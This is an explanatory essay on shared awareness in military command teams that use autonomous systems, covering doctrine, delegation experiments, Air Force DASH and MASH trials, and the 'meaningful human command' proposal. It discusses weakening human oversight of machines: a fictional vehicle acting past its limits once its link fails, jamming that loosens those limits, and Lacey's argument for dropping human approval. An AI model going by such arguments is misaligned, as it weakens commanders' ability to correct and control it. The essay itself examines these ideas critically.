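# Shared awareness in military command and control with autonomous systems

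## What is command and control, and what are autonomous systems?

Command and control (C2) is the work of deciding what a military force should do, directing it, and adjusting as the situation changes. Commanders do this work in teams with staff officers who gather reports and draft orders, subordinate commanders who carry out the orders, and operators who fly aircraft or watch sensors. Autonomous systems, which are machines that select some of their own actions, now do part of the work. How well a team can act depends partly on whether its members understand the situation in compatible ways. Research on this shared understanding draws on military doctrine, the psychology of decision making, and engineering studies of automation.

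### The functions of command and control

*Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's doctrine manual on the subject, defines command and control as the authority and direction that a designated commander exercises over forces to accomplish a mission. Command is the authority itself, together with responsibility for whatever the force does or fails to do. Commanders may delegate authority, but they keep the responsibility. Control is the regulation of the force so that its actions follow the commander's intent. It depends on information, because the commander changes the plan in response to reports from subordinate units.

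*Understanding Command and Control* (Alberts and Hayes, 2006) describes command and control as a set of functions: establishing intent (the goal and the acceptable risks in pursuing it), determining roles and relationships, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring the situation and the force's progress. It also includes leadership, which means inspiring people, building trust and training them, and the provision of resources. One commander need not perform all these functions. Several people might, or the functions might get done without anyone having arranged it. The Army, by contrast, holds that command is personal and that only an individual can hold it, not a headquarters. This disagreement matters once a machine takes over a function such as monitoring. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out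 that an account that is neutral about who performs each function makes it possible to describe such a change before settling whether doctrine permits it.

These functions are distinct from the equipment used to perform them. Radios, servers and screens belong to what the U.S. Army calls the command and control system, an arrangement of people, processes, networks and command posts. The Army ranks people as the most important of these. A headquarters could have excellent networks and still have poor command and control, for instance because its officers never agreed on who decides what.

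Alberts and Hayes observe that a mission can fail under inspired command or succeed under incompetent command, because so many other things affect the outcome. They would rather measure the functions of command directly, for example by asking whether participants understand the intent and how quickly they notice a change in circumstances. Their warning also applies to experiments that score teams only by missions completed.

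### Mission command

Under mission command, the U.S. Army's preferred approach to C2, the commander states the purpose of an operation and its intended end state, and subordinates choose the means. The idea goes back to Prussian officers who reformed their army after Napoleon defeated it at Jena. They realised that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff, and would respond faster if they had the authority to act on what they saw. The German name for the method is *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics".

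The U.S. Army gives much the same reasons today. No plan can account for every possibility, and no single person knows enough, or can decide fast enough, to make every important choice in combat. Subordinates may therefore depart from their orders, within limits. They consider whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation, and whether the action furthers the commander's intent. They report first if there is time, and otherwise act without doing so.

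The manual illustrates the method with a case from 17 January 1991. Lieutenant General Frederick Franks of VII Corps, in Saudi Arabia, heard over the radio that 55 Iraqi tanks had crossed the Kuwaiti border. Within seconds, the commander of his aviation brigade, who had been listening on the same channel, reported that he had alerted two battalions of attack helicopters. The commander of the cavalry regiment nearest the tanks then reported that he had ordered a unit forward to find them. Neither had waited for orders from Franks. They could act on their own because they worked from the same report and had a good idea of what Franks would want, and the method depends on both conditions. Advocates of the method chose this story to recommend it, and the manual supports its case with histories of this sort rather than with comparisons against more centralised command.

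### Dynamic task environments

Mission command presumes that the situation will keep changing after the commander gives the order. In 1992, the psychologist Berndt Brehmer set out an influential account of dynamic decision making, which deals with situations of this kind. A person must make a series of interdependent decisions in real time, while the world changes both by itself and because of what the person does. A setting with these properties is called a dynamic task environment.

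In a hypothetical case, a brigade's staff sends an unmanned aircraft to watch a column of trucks at a road junction, but the trucks have gone by the time it arrives. The operator must choose which road to search, then an altitude, then perhaps whether to request a second aircraft. Each choice limits the next, because fuel used over the western road is no longer available for the northern one. The trucks keep moving whatever she decides, but her actions can also affect them. If she descends for a clearer image, the drivers may hear the engine and pull off under the trees. She also can't pause events while she thinks, so if she takes ten minutes to compare roads, the trucks get another ten minutes' start.

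Brehmer's conditions could also describe a forest fire, but in war an opponent may try to mislead. The U.S. Army stresses that all sides in a war act, react, learn and adapt. Its doctrine also borrows the old terms "chance" and "friction" from military theory. Chance refers to unexpected events beyond anyone's control, and friction to the obstacles that make even simple tasks hard.

*Cognitive Support for Real-Time Dynamic Decision Making* presents two studies of how decision makers manage their attention. It divides their work into monitoring, which means keeping track of the important variables, and control, which here means only generating, comparing and selecting actions. Both draw on the same limited attention, so an operator absorbed in choosing between roads is probably not watching the fuel gauge. This gives a staff a reason to hand one of the two jobs to a machine.

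### Automation and autonomy

Most of the machines that have taken on such jobs so far are examples of automation. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, use that word for technology that gathers data, processes information, makes decisions or controls a process within a narrow task that its designers could program in advance. Autonomy, as they describe it, could also respond to situations its designers did not plan for, and it has some authority to direct its own actions towards a goal. They give the example of a pilot who sets heading and altitude on an autopilot much as people select a floor in a lift. The same pilot would probably recoil from flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone instead of his trusted wingman. His safety depends on a machine in both cases, but he can easily verify what the autopilot does, while he has to rely on the drone for help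 in circumstances that nobody can list beforehand.

The line between automation and autonomy is less firm than the definitions suggest. Lyons and colleagues themselves grant that machines are deterministic and algorithmic, so the distinction depends on how a person perceives the machine. Adaptive automation is one intermediate case. It changes its behaviour when it detects, say, that the operator is overloaded, but the designer or operator has fixed the threshold and the response in advance. A workable test is to take one function at a time and ask who or what selects the next action. An aircraft that flies through a list of waypoints is automated. If the operator instead gives it the goal of finding the trucks and keeping them in view, and its software selects the path, it is autonomous in that function, even if people decide everything else about the mission.

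An autonomous system is a machine, physical or software, that selects some of its own actions towards a goal without step-by-step human direction. It need not resemble a person. Lyons and colleagues contrast an automated warehouse cart, which might be highly autonomous but have no apparent social relationship with the people around it, with Paro, a robotic baby seal that elicits social responses but has no autonomy. An autonomous system is a machine teammate when it and the human members of a team depend on each other's work. The term does not imply that the machine has a mind.

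The most visible autonomous systems are aircraft, boats and ground vehicles without a crew. However, an unmanned vehicle is not necessarily autonomous, since a person at a console may be steering it the whole way, and military texts often do not specify which is meant. For example, under the March 2025 revision of the U.S. Army's main operations manual, units should make contact using sensors, unmanned systems or the smallest element possible, according to *Army Rewrites Drone Doctrine Force-Wide as "Drone Dominance" Becomes Priority* in the trade outlet Inside Unmanned Systems. Either a remotely piloted drone or an autonomous one would fit that guidance.

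A swarm is a group of vehicles that coordinate their movements. The operator directs the group, perhaps by marking an area to search, and the vehicles' software divides the area among them. The operator may not know which vehicle will go where, and usually does not need to.

Planning aids are software with no physical body. A program that calculates the fuel for a route whenever an officer presses a key is automation. Richard and colleagues describe a more independent planning aid in one of five scenarios they wrote to illustrate possible uses. Commanders supply a campaign objective, and the software generates courses of action over a long planning cycle. It delegates questions about supply, strikes and intelligence collection to subordinate programs, keeps its planning history between sessions, and revises the options without waiting for instructions when the enemy moves.

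Developers can build such software on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to text. An agent combines the model with a memory, tools such as database searches and sensor feeds, and a control loop. The loop passes the goal and the current state to the model. The model's output selects a tool, the result goes into the memory, and the loop runs again. Because each output becomes part of the next input, small variations accumulate, and two runs from an identical starting point may end differently. Richard and colleagues infer this divergence mainly from the way agents work; they did not test any in a command post. They report that in June 2026 the United States Department of War launched Agent Network, in which agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options.

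### Situation awareness and mental models

The person making a decision needs some awareness of the situation, no matter how much of the observing a machine does. In 1988, Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review of research for the American military, still uses her definition.

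Suppose the operator has found her trucks again. They are fifteen kilometres south of a bridge, driving north at thirty kilometres an hour, and her display shows that the aircraft can stay for another twenty minutes. This is perception, the first level. The second is comprehension, when she understands that the trucks may get in the way of her brigade's infantry, which plans to cross the bridge this afternoon. The third is projection, when she works out that the trucks will reach the bridge in half an hour, ten minutes after her aircraft has to turn for home. She needs this projection to see that somebody has to decide now whether to send a second aircraft, which a colleague could miss even after reading every number on the display correctly.

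She moves from one level to the next largely by using her mental model, her internal account of how the things in front of her behave. She knows, for example, that loaded trucks slow down on hills and that the aircraft burns more fuel into a headwind. The National Academies committee distinguishes mental models, which are general and fairly static, from situation models, which represent the current situation and need continual updating.

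An operator who perceives a situation correctly can still misjudge what will happen next if her mental model is faulty. For example, an aircraft's software might follow the largest moving object in view, while the operator believes that it follows whichever vehicle she has marked. As long as the truck she marked is the largest moving object in view, she cannot discover her mistake. When a larger bus drives past, her projection of where the aircraft will go next is wrong.

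Autonomous systems also give people more to keep track of. In a team with fixed roles, everyone learns once who does which task. The committee notes that if tasks pass back and forth between people and machines during a mission, somebody has to keep track of who is doing what as part of situation awareness.

### The common operational picture

Military organisations try to give everyone the same facts through a common operational picture, one display of relevant facts, such as unit positions, that several commands use. Staffs once kept it on paper maps with symbols for friendly and enemy troops, and now mostly produce it electronically. A commentary from the Williams Foundation (2017), an Australian defence organisation, criticises the doctrinal definition of the picture as a "single identical display". An identical display requires everyone to have all the information, which is difficult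 when a network has little capacity or is under attack. It also implies that someone at the centre decides what everyone should see.

Even if the network works and forty officers see the same accurate screen, they may understand it differently. The screen mostly supplies material for the first of Endsley's levels, perception. Comprehension and projection depend on the viewer's task and mental model. The National Academies committee gives the example of weather. An air operations officer needs to work out how it will affect flight patterns and delays, while an army officer needs to work out how it will affect troop positions and supply vehicles. Similarly, the symbol for the trucks might mean a supply column to an intelligence officer and a heavy load on an old bridge to an engineer. Both could be right, but each could wrongly assume that the other has seen the same problem.

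Old data also causes trouble. If the symbol shows where the trucks were eight minutes ago, they are now four kilometres further on. An officer who does not know how often the feed updates may fail to allow for this and send a patrol to an empty stretch of road. Worse, if the symbol is wrong and everyone trusts it, they will all agree on something false.

*Battle Command Teams' Workload* provides some experimental evidence that understanding can fail to converge. Objective measures of agreement between participants' mental models were low compared with more subjective measures of workload and understanding, and they did not improve during the experiment. The least experienced command level showed the highest and most consistent agreement. The investigators could not determine whether doctrine, training, organisation or the command tools were responsible, so we can learn little about displays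 in particular from the result.

The National Academies committee would tailor each display to its user's role, to reduce overload, and add filters that let the user see, when needed, what someone in another position is looking at and what that information means for that person's work. This is very different from giving everyone the same display, and it fits the idea that each team member needs the awareness their own role requires, and compatible understanding only of the parts of the situation that several roles share.

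## How does command work change when autonomous systems join a team?

### One decision, from detection to order

Suppose the trucks are driving towards the bridge again, but this time people do all the work. The operator flies the aircraft while a colleague runs its camera. He notices shapes on the road, zooms in and decides they are trucks. Their mission commander reports the sighting to brigade headquarters, where an intelligence officer compares it with other reports from that morning and concludes that the trucks belong to the enemy. The operations officer works out that they will reach the bridge before the infantry does. He asks the artillery which guns are in range and the engineers how much damage the bridge can take, then drafts two or three courses of action, the military term for alternative plans. The commander picks one, and the staff write the order.

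When autonomous systems join the same team, software flies the aircraft and keeps the trucks in view. A recognition program labels the trucks and puts a symbol on the common operational picture. A second program lists the units that could act against them, and a third combines those units into courses of action and estimates the time and risk of each. The commander still chooses the course of action, and the staff still send the order.

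The U.S. Air Force has asked software developers to build roughly this chain. In a 2026 experiment, seven teams worked on three functions called Perceive Actionable Entity, Match Effector and Generate Battle Courses of Action, as Edwards reports in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (2026). An effector is anything that produces the effect a commander wants, such as a gun or a jammer. The air battle managers who would use these tools prepare options for commanders but have no authority to carry out space or cyber operations themselves, so a program that proposes a cyber attack within seconds does not shorten the wait for approval.

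Some old tasks disappear, such as reading map coordinates over the radio, copying them into another program or looking up the range of a gun. More often, a machine takes over a task and a person has to supervise it. For *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 experts on unmanned vehicles. They divided each crew member's work into monitoring, detecting problems, assessing them and deciding what to do. They reasoned that this core work would remain but people would do it differently. For example, operators at the time watched the engine's oil level and temperature themselves, while a future supervisor would probably leave the gauges to software and check that the software was working. Cook and Smallman held the interviews in 2012 and asked the experts to imagine the world about twenty years later, so the findings are informed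 expectations rather than observed changes.

Autonomous systems also create new tasks for people. Before the planning program starts, somebody has to set its limits, such as that the bridge must stay standing. An engineer in the room might have brought this up without being asked. Somebody also has to check the output for plans that seem sensible but would fail. People handle the exceptions too. If a school bus joins the column and the recognition program cannot classify it, the program refers it to an operator, who may have been looking at something else for the past twenty minutes.

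The staff must also keep track of what information the machine has. If an infantry commander radios that his troops will cross an hour early, officers within earshot learn this at once, but the planning program has only the data that a person or a data feed has entered. It may keep producing plans that are correct only for the old crossing time.

At the time of the interviews, the Pentagon planned for one supervisor to take over the work of two or three people and manage several vehicles at once. Cook and Smallman point out that this supervisor will have the same limited attention and memory as today's operator. Adding a second layer of software to monitor the first gives the supervisor one more system to watch.

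### Degrees of delegation

How much of this supervision remains depends on how far people delegate each task. Cook and Smallman used a five-step scale, which they illustrated with an aircraft's engine readings. At the first step, a person watches all the readings. At the second, software raises an alert for every abnormal value and the person decides which ones matter. At the third, the software selects a few values for the person to approve or dismiss. At the fourth, it acts on its selection unless the person objects within a set time. At the fifth, it acts and the person cannot object.

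*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) tested four degrees of delegation. Each participant watched video from four simulated drones, which flew themselves along separate routes through a desert town and looked for soldiers. The participant had to make sure that every soldier was correctly labelled as friendly, enemy or neutral, and then choose a route free of enemies for a supply convoy. Everyone did one five-minute mission at each degree of delegation, in varying order. Of the 49 participants who completed the study, the investigators analysed 41, excluding two for limited English and six whose trust scores or behaviour were far from the average. The participants' average age was 24, and more than half had no experience with drones.

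In the manual setting, the drones photographed the soldiers they found and the participant labelled them. In the advice setting, a message suggested a label, but the participant still had to select one. In the consent setting, the software had already selected the label, and the participant confirmed or changed it. In the veto setting, the software labelled and filed each target by itself, and the participant could review and correct the filed items.

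The name "veto" is slightly misleading. The experimenters took their settings from a ten-level scale. At level six, the machine gives a person limited time to object before it acts. Their veto setting was level seven, where the machine acts first and then informs the person. The difference hardly matters for labels, which a participant can change afterwards, but it matters a great deal for an artillery shell, which cannot be recalled.

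The experimenters made the drones miss two targets in every mission and mislabel two more in every setting except manual. Participants knew that the drones would be right only about 90% of the time.

| Result | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
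| Wrong convoy routes, out of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Participants did significantly better under consent and veto than under manual and advice on the first three measures. Advice brought no significant gain over manual. Under advice, the software supplied a label that was usually right, but participants still had to inspect each picture and make the selection, as several of them pointed out. Participants also rated advice the least effective of the four settings.

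Overall accuracy was similar under consent and veto, but participants left a larger share of wrong labels uncorrected as the degree of delegation rose, with the largest share under veto. They also found fewer missed targets under veto than in any other setting, including manual. The overall score only partly reflects this, because the software gets most labels right whether or not anybody checks. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that participants became complacent, but did not measure where they were looking.

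They favour consent for this kind of work, and I think the results on accuracy and error-catching mostly bear them out.

Only advice produced no wrong routes, so the data do not fit the paper's further claim that consent led to the best choice of routes. The numbers are small, and the paper reports no statistical test for them. The experiment put one person, usually a novice, in charge of four drones for five minutes. There was no staff or second commander, so the experiment cannot show how delegation affects what team members know about each other's work.

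### DASH and MASH

The U.S. Air Force's experiments resemble a command post more closely, although the published accounts give much less detail. CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* reports that the series, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), began in April 2025. Software developers and military operators spend about two weeks together building tools and trying them in simulated battles.

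Major General Robert Claude told reporters, including those of Breaking Defense (2025), that software in the second experiment generated attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff. According to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*, people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, and the software took about eight seconds to produce ten. The factor of 400 compares the time per plan, which was 320 seconds for people and 0.8 seconds for the software. A commander waiting for the whole set would have it 120 times sooner.

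Some of the machine's plans would not have worked. One proposed infrared-guided weapons without allowing for the weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. General Claude expected that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the plans.

Checking the plans that software generates could become a large job. The Department of War reported that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. It said the software was as accurate as humans, and that in one case 70% of the recommendations were valid. At that rate, about 90 of every 300 plans would be invalid. No staff could read them all in time, so another program would have to rank them, and that ranking would determine most of what the commander sees.

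DASH 3 followed in September 2025, with seven software teams and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. According to DVIDS, the American military's media service, people typically took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48% of their options counted as viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met the same standard.

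This comparison is between the best tool and typical human performance. DVIDS gives no scores for the other tools or for the best human team. The figures come from the programme that ran the experiment, and the account does not specify how many plans there were, who judged them, or whether the judges knew which ones a machine had made. It also gives no reason why fewer than half of the trained operators' plans were viable. The task may have been very hard, or the conditions unfamiliar.

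Another problem is that the DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, which the software had handled poorly in DASH 2. People introduced closed airfields and delays by hand instead. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that the tools had overcome this weakness. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said that his team observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors, of the kind that a hurried officer is likely to miss.

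The times also leave out any time people spent checking and correcting the machine's plans. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. If people have to supply the rest, their work adds to the time from problem to order. DVIDS reports neither that added time nor any measure of shared awareness. An officer who spends 19 minutes building a plan probably learns why the alternatives fail, but one who receives a plan in under a minute may not. Three officers who receive the same plan may each have a different idea of the reasons for it.

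A much smaller study has a similar gap but describes its design more fully. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) tested four Brazilian Air Force image analysts and a language model, running without an internet connection, on the same ten questions about the analysts' own technical manual. Both scored eight out of ten, but the analysts took 26.5 minutes on average and the model took 7.1. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from planning a strike, and the researchers call the work a pilot. They propose that analysts use the model, but they have not yet tested this.

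In May 2026 the U.S. Air Force ran a larger event called MASH (Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which joined tools for the three functions into one chain. A program called an orchestrator let the companies' tools exchange data and definitions, so that one tool could use another's description of a target. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports that Ohlund said initial trends showed a significant acceleration in decision making, but that analysis was continuing. The latest DASH, reported in September 2026, put a member of the Space Force in charge of a crew that worked alongside Air Force battle managers. ExecutiveGov reports that its organisers collected data on workload and took this to support the view that both services face the same decision problems. Neither account gives a figure to compare with DASH 3's 97%.

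### Maven in African Lion 2026

The U.S. Army also used such software, Palantir's Maven, in Morocco during African Lion 2026, a large field exercise with 30 partner nations. Maven takes in battlefield data, looks for patterns and ranks information for commanders, including possible targets. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News in *AI warfare is here* (2026) that his team made one decision there in three minutes, and that it might have taken "two or three hours" five years earlier.

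If one officer's estimate of how long a similar decision used to take is right, this one took between a fortieth and a sixtieth of that time. But nobody timed the two methods on the same problem, and the networks and procedures may also have changed over five years. The report gives no count of wrong targets.

The exercise shows how the work was divided. Dozens of people sat in an operations centre in Agadir, hundreds of miles from the mock battlefield. They could query the data in plain English through a language model, which military and industry sources identified as Anthropic's Claude. In the drill that Leonguerrero described, a person approved the target and ordered the artillery to fire. Any checking by that person had to fit within the three minutes, and we do not know how much of that time was left for it.

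ULTRA, a robotic ground vehicle, had a different division of labour. Its operator marked a destination with a few clicks on a laptop, and the vehicle drove itself there, avoiding obstacles. This is delegation by function, since the operator handed over the driving but kept control of the machine gun. A representative of the manufacturer said the gun could technically be automated too.

### Orders given in advance

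In all of these cases, people could see the machine's output and reply to it. But an enemy can jam the communications link, or hills can block it, leaving the machine with only its sensors and any orders it received earlier.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional case in which a soldier is unconscious after an attack and needs surgery. Helicopters cannot come because of enemy air defences, so the commander sends him to hospital in an autonomous ground vehicle. The vehicle's software offers three routes. The commander chooses a partly covered track through trees, gives concealment priority over speed, and sets two limits. The vehicle must report at once if its risk of detection rises above the normal range, and it must notify the commander with a recommendation if a detour adds more than 5% to the journey time.

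On the way, dry ground throws up more dust than expected. The software slows the vehicle, which adds 2 to 3%, and sends a short message. The commander agrees. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7%. The software sends a request, but the vehicle is in a dead zone. The request does not get through, and the software takes the detour anyway. The link returns partway round, and the commander approves the detour.

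His order specified when the vehicle should notify him, but not what it should do if it couldn't. For a surveillance aircraft, "fly home" might be a good default. But a vehicle carrying a dying man has no safe default, because he could die whether it waits at the tree or drives into the open. Somebody has to decide beforehand which limits still apply when contact fails, and if the commander doesn't think of it, a programmer could end up deciding.

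In the story, the machine gets more freedom when it loses contact. Hepworth and colleagues call this a failsafe mode at a higher level of autonomy. It resembles the freedom a human subordinate has under mission command, but it also means an enemy can loosen the machine's limits by jamming the link. A commander might accept this for an ambulance but not for an armed vehicle.

While the vehicle and headquarters are out of contact, the information each has goes out of date. If the hospital moves, or friendly engineers lay mines across the detour, the vehicle's software will still use the old information. Headquarters will still expect the vehicle to be on its original route. Orders given in advance therefore need a purpose and either an expiry time or a condition under which they lapse.

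Hepworth and colleagues report that in 2023 the researcher Devitt proposed a systematic way to write such orders for autonomous systems. These "advance control directives" are modeled on the medical directives in which patients set out the care they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves. They list well-bounded actions for a range of scenarios. The ground vehicle in the story instead works from a statement of intent, which covers more situations but leaves more to interpretation.

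### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues use their story to argue for replacing "meaningful human control", the focus of much of the debate about autonomous weapons, with "meaningful human command". They define meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which a person directly oversees a system and can intervene. It usually requires that operators have proper training and information, as well as the means and time to step in, that the system behaves predictably, and that somebody is accountable for it. Under meaningful human command, a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine selects the means within those bounds, much as a subordinate does under mission command.

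Part of their argument is that a system that needs constant supervision also needs a constant link, which an opponent can attack. Supervision also takes time, which cancels some of the speed that armed forces want from autonomy. They add that armed forces already assign responsibility through command, so the new concept would fit existing institutions better than direct control by an individual operator.

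Hepworth and colleagues also revise Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment of whether machines could satisfy the principles of mission command. Bunker thought that machines could accept risk but could not take part in mutual trust, and he gave a mixed answer on shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues agree with him on risk and trust but change the other four answers to yes, with qualifications for understanding and initiative. They argue that a commander can have confidence in a machine even though the machine does not trust anyone.

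This revision leans heavily on the fictional story. The vehicle interprets the commander's intent correctly because the story's writers made it do so, which is no evidence that a real vehicle would. Hepworth and colleagues concede that shared understanding between people and machines is an open research problem, and that researchers have neither defined nor measured the machine's side of it. They also accept that it may be impossible to predict what such a system will do in every circumstance, so they propose using constraints to shape its choices and giving commanders realistic training with it.

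The contrast between the proposal and meaningful human control may also be too sharp. Even under the proposal's own definition, control does not require a person to steer the machine. The commander in the story compares routes, sets numerical limits and receives reports throughout the journey, and an advocate of meaningful control could welcome all of it. The proposal does give up the assurance that someone can step in before the machine acts. Whether that is acceptable surely depends on the action, which is easy to overlook when one concept covers both ambulances and weapons.

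Accountability is less settled than the proposal suggests. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a chain of human decisions always precedes a machine's deployment, and they would hold the whole military unit accountable. Under U.S. Army doctrine, however, the individual commander remains responsible. If the vehicle had driven into an ambush on its detour, the commander would have had to answer for a choice he did not make, even though he had expressly asked to be told first.

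People may also misread the behavior of a machine they command because they think of it as a soldier. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers conclude that it has grown attached to him, but it follows him because a quirk in its software gives extra weight to familiar data. They would therefore predict the vehicle's movements wrongly once the data changed.

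Some officers would delegate less than the proposal does, and some writers would delegate more. One soldier in Morocco, who did not give his name, told CBS News that he would never be comfortable delegating the decisions he makes as an officer. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, argues that a force will lose if it insists on having people approve each action (in the loop) or even supervise with the power to stop it (on the loop). Commander's intent would then matter more than ever, since people would contribute little else once fighting began. Lacey assumes that machines will soon match people at every cognitive task, and he offers no test of whether a machine could carry out a commander's intent faithfully.

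In the story of the wounded soldier, the commander's final message approves the detour the vehicle had chosen and tells it to continue, but by then he had very little left to decide. The vehicle was already partway round, and turning back would have delayed the casualty further.

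## What does it mean for a team to share awareness?

A team can lose track of what its members know even when every radio works. Researchers have proposed several accounts of what members need to share to prevent this. The accounts differ mostly over whether awareness is in each person's head, in the overlap between what members know, in the whole system of people and equipment, or in the messages that pass between them.

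### Two meanings of the phrase

In 1998, Generals Paul Kern and John Abrams told the U.S. Senate that shared situational awareness meant a clear, accurate and common picture of the battlefield that showed leaders at every level where they were, where their friends were, and where the enemy was. In *Defining and Measuring Shared Situational Awareness*, a study for the Center for Naval Analyses, Nofi (2000) objected that leaders also need to know about plans, supplies, personalities and much else. He complained that almost everyone who wrote on the subject assumed that readers already agreed on a definition.

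Nofi noticed that people used the phrase in two senses. "Awareness of a shared situation" means that we know we are in the same situation, while "shared awareness of a situation" means that we understand it in the same way. In the earlier example of the brigade watching trucks drive towards a bridge, the drone operator and the infantry commander have the first kind of awareness because both know they are dealing with the same trucks and bridge. If the operator thinks the trucks are carrying enemy troops and the commander thinks they are carrying refugees, they lack the second kind.

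Conversely, two patrols on opposite sides of a road might both correctly identify an enemy column, with neither knowing the other is there. They understand the column in the same way but do not know that they share a situation, and if both open fire they may hit each other. According to Nofi, the armed forces and most researchers use the term in the second sense.

Nofi drew the awareness of three team members as three overlapping circles. Each pair of circles overlaps, and all three share a smaller area in the middle. The size of that area matters less to him than whether it covers what the three need to have in common, which depends on the mission. The number of possible overlaps also grows quickly with the size of the team. Four people have 11: six pairs, four trios and the whole team. Nofi used factorials and incorrectly got 24. A staff of ten has 1,013. Nobody could manage that many deliberately,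 so a team has to decide which ones it can neglect.

### Endsley's team situation awareness

Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into perception, comprehension and projection. She defines team situation awareness, as the National Academies committee quotes her, as the degree to which each member has the awareness that his or her responsibilities require. The unit of analysis is still the individual. If the intelligence officer knows that the bridge is weak but the engineer who needs to know does not, the team's awareness is incomplete.

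Endsley and Jones later defined shared awareness more narrowly, as the degree to which team members have the same awareness of the information they both need. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, list four things that support it on this account: knowledge of what information members need in common, devices such as screens to carry that information, shared mental models to interpret it, and processes such as a clear division of tasks. They object that the account analyzes the result, shared awareness, but explains little about how a team develops and maintains it.

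The best argument for Endsley's approach is that designers can act on it. They can list what each team member needs to know and find out who lacks any of it. However, an unexpected event may change the list. For example, an engineer who did not need the weather forecast in the morning will need it once the river starts to rise.

*Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (Humr, Canan and Demir, 2024) notes that research on human-machine teams uses "team" and "shared" situation awareness interchangeably, and follows that usage. This is risky because one can rise while the other falls.

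### Agreement and accuracy

In an invented example, a navigator, a pilot and a photographer operate an unmanned aircraft, and twelve facts matter to their mission. The navigator needs facts 1 to 6, the pilot needs 4 to 9, and the photographer needs 7 to 12. The navigator and pilot both need 4, 5 and 6, and the pilot and photographer both need 7, 8 and 9, so six of the twelve facts are shared.

Suppose fact 5 is the lowest safe altitude over the next target, and the correct value is 3,000 feet. If only the pilot believes it is 2,000, the crew meets 17 of its 18 needs and agrees on five of the six shared facts. If the navigator also believes it is 2,000, the crew agrees on all six shared facts but meets only 16 needs, so agreement has risen while accuracy has fallen.

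| Case | Needs met, out of 18 | Shared facts agreed on, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is right | 18 | 6 |
| Only the pilot is wrong about fact 5 | 17 | 5 |
| Navigator and pilot hold different wrong values for fact 5 | 16 | 5 |
| Navigator and pilot hold the same wrong value for fact 5 | 16 | 6 |
| Only the navigator is wrong about fact 2 | 17 | 6 |

The last row shows another gap. Only the navigator needs fact 2, so a test of agreement between crew members would miss the mistake.

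Knowing whether team members agree is still useful, because if two people disagree about the altitude, at least one of them must be wrong, and the crew has a chance to find the error. If the pilot announces that he is descending to 2,000 feet and that figure is wrong, a navigator who has the correct figure can stop him, but one who has the same wrong figure has no reason to object because the announcement matches what she expected.

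She may also become more confident, since hearing a colleague repeat the same figure probably makes people surer of it, whether or not it is right. Nofi reproduces a grid by the psychologist Barry McGuinness that separates having the right information from feeling sure of it. McGuinness thought the worst combination was to be wrong and sure, because an unsure operator will look for more information.

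*Measuring and Predicting Shared SA* (Saner et al., 2009) therefore holds that teams need an "accurate common understanding". Measuring how accurate that understanding is, or how fully a working team shares it, is a separate problem. Even in the invented crew, the count gives every need equal weight, although a wrong altitude could destroy the aircraft and a wrong camera setting would only spoil a photograph.

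### Shared awareness as similar understanding

*Understanding Information Age Warfare* (Alberts et al., 2001) defines shared awareness as a state in which two or more parties develop a similar awareness of a situation. It distinguishes between a physical domain, which contains objects such as trucks and bridges, an information domain, which contains reports and sensor data, and a cognitive domain, which is in people's minds. If a staff officer sends a report to a colleague, they share information. They share awareness only if the colleague reads the report and comes to understand the situation in a similar way. The colleague's training, experience and view of the world may lead him to a different conclusion.

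Alberts and colleagues also use "awareness" more narrowly than Endsley does. They limit it to what people know about the past and present, and use "understanding" for the grasp of what the situation may become. In their terms, two officers could share awareness of where the trucks are and still disagree about where they will go.

The more closely people must work together, the more similar their awareness has to be. Shared awareness matters most when forces have to act together without a detailed plan. The Allies coordinated the Normandy landings through elaborate planning, but nineteenth-century commanders could support one another by "marching to the sound of the guns", because each knew what the noise meant and what to do about it. The two commanders in 1991 did much the same thing by radio when they reacted to the report of Iraqi tanks before General Franks gave an order.

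Similar awareness can still be inaccurate. The navigator and pilot who both wrongly believe the figure is 2,000 feet have perfectly similar awareness of fact 5. Alberts and colleagues recognise that information may not match reality, and they propose separate measures for the quality of information and for how well an organisation shares it. Anyone who reported only the sharing measure would miss the crew's mistake.

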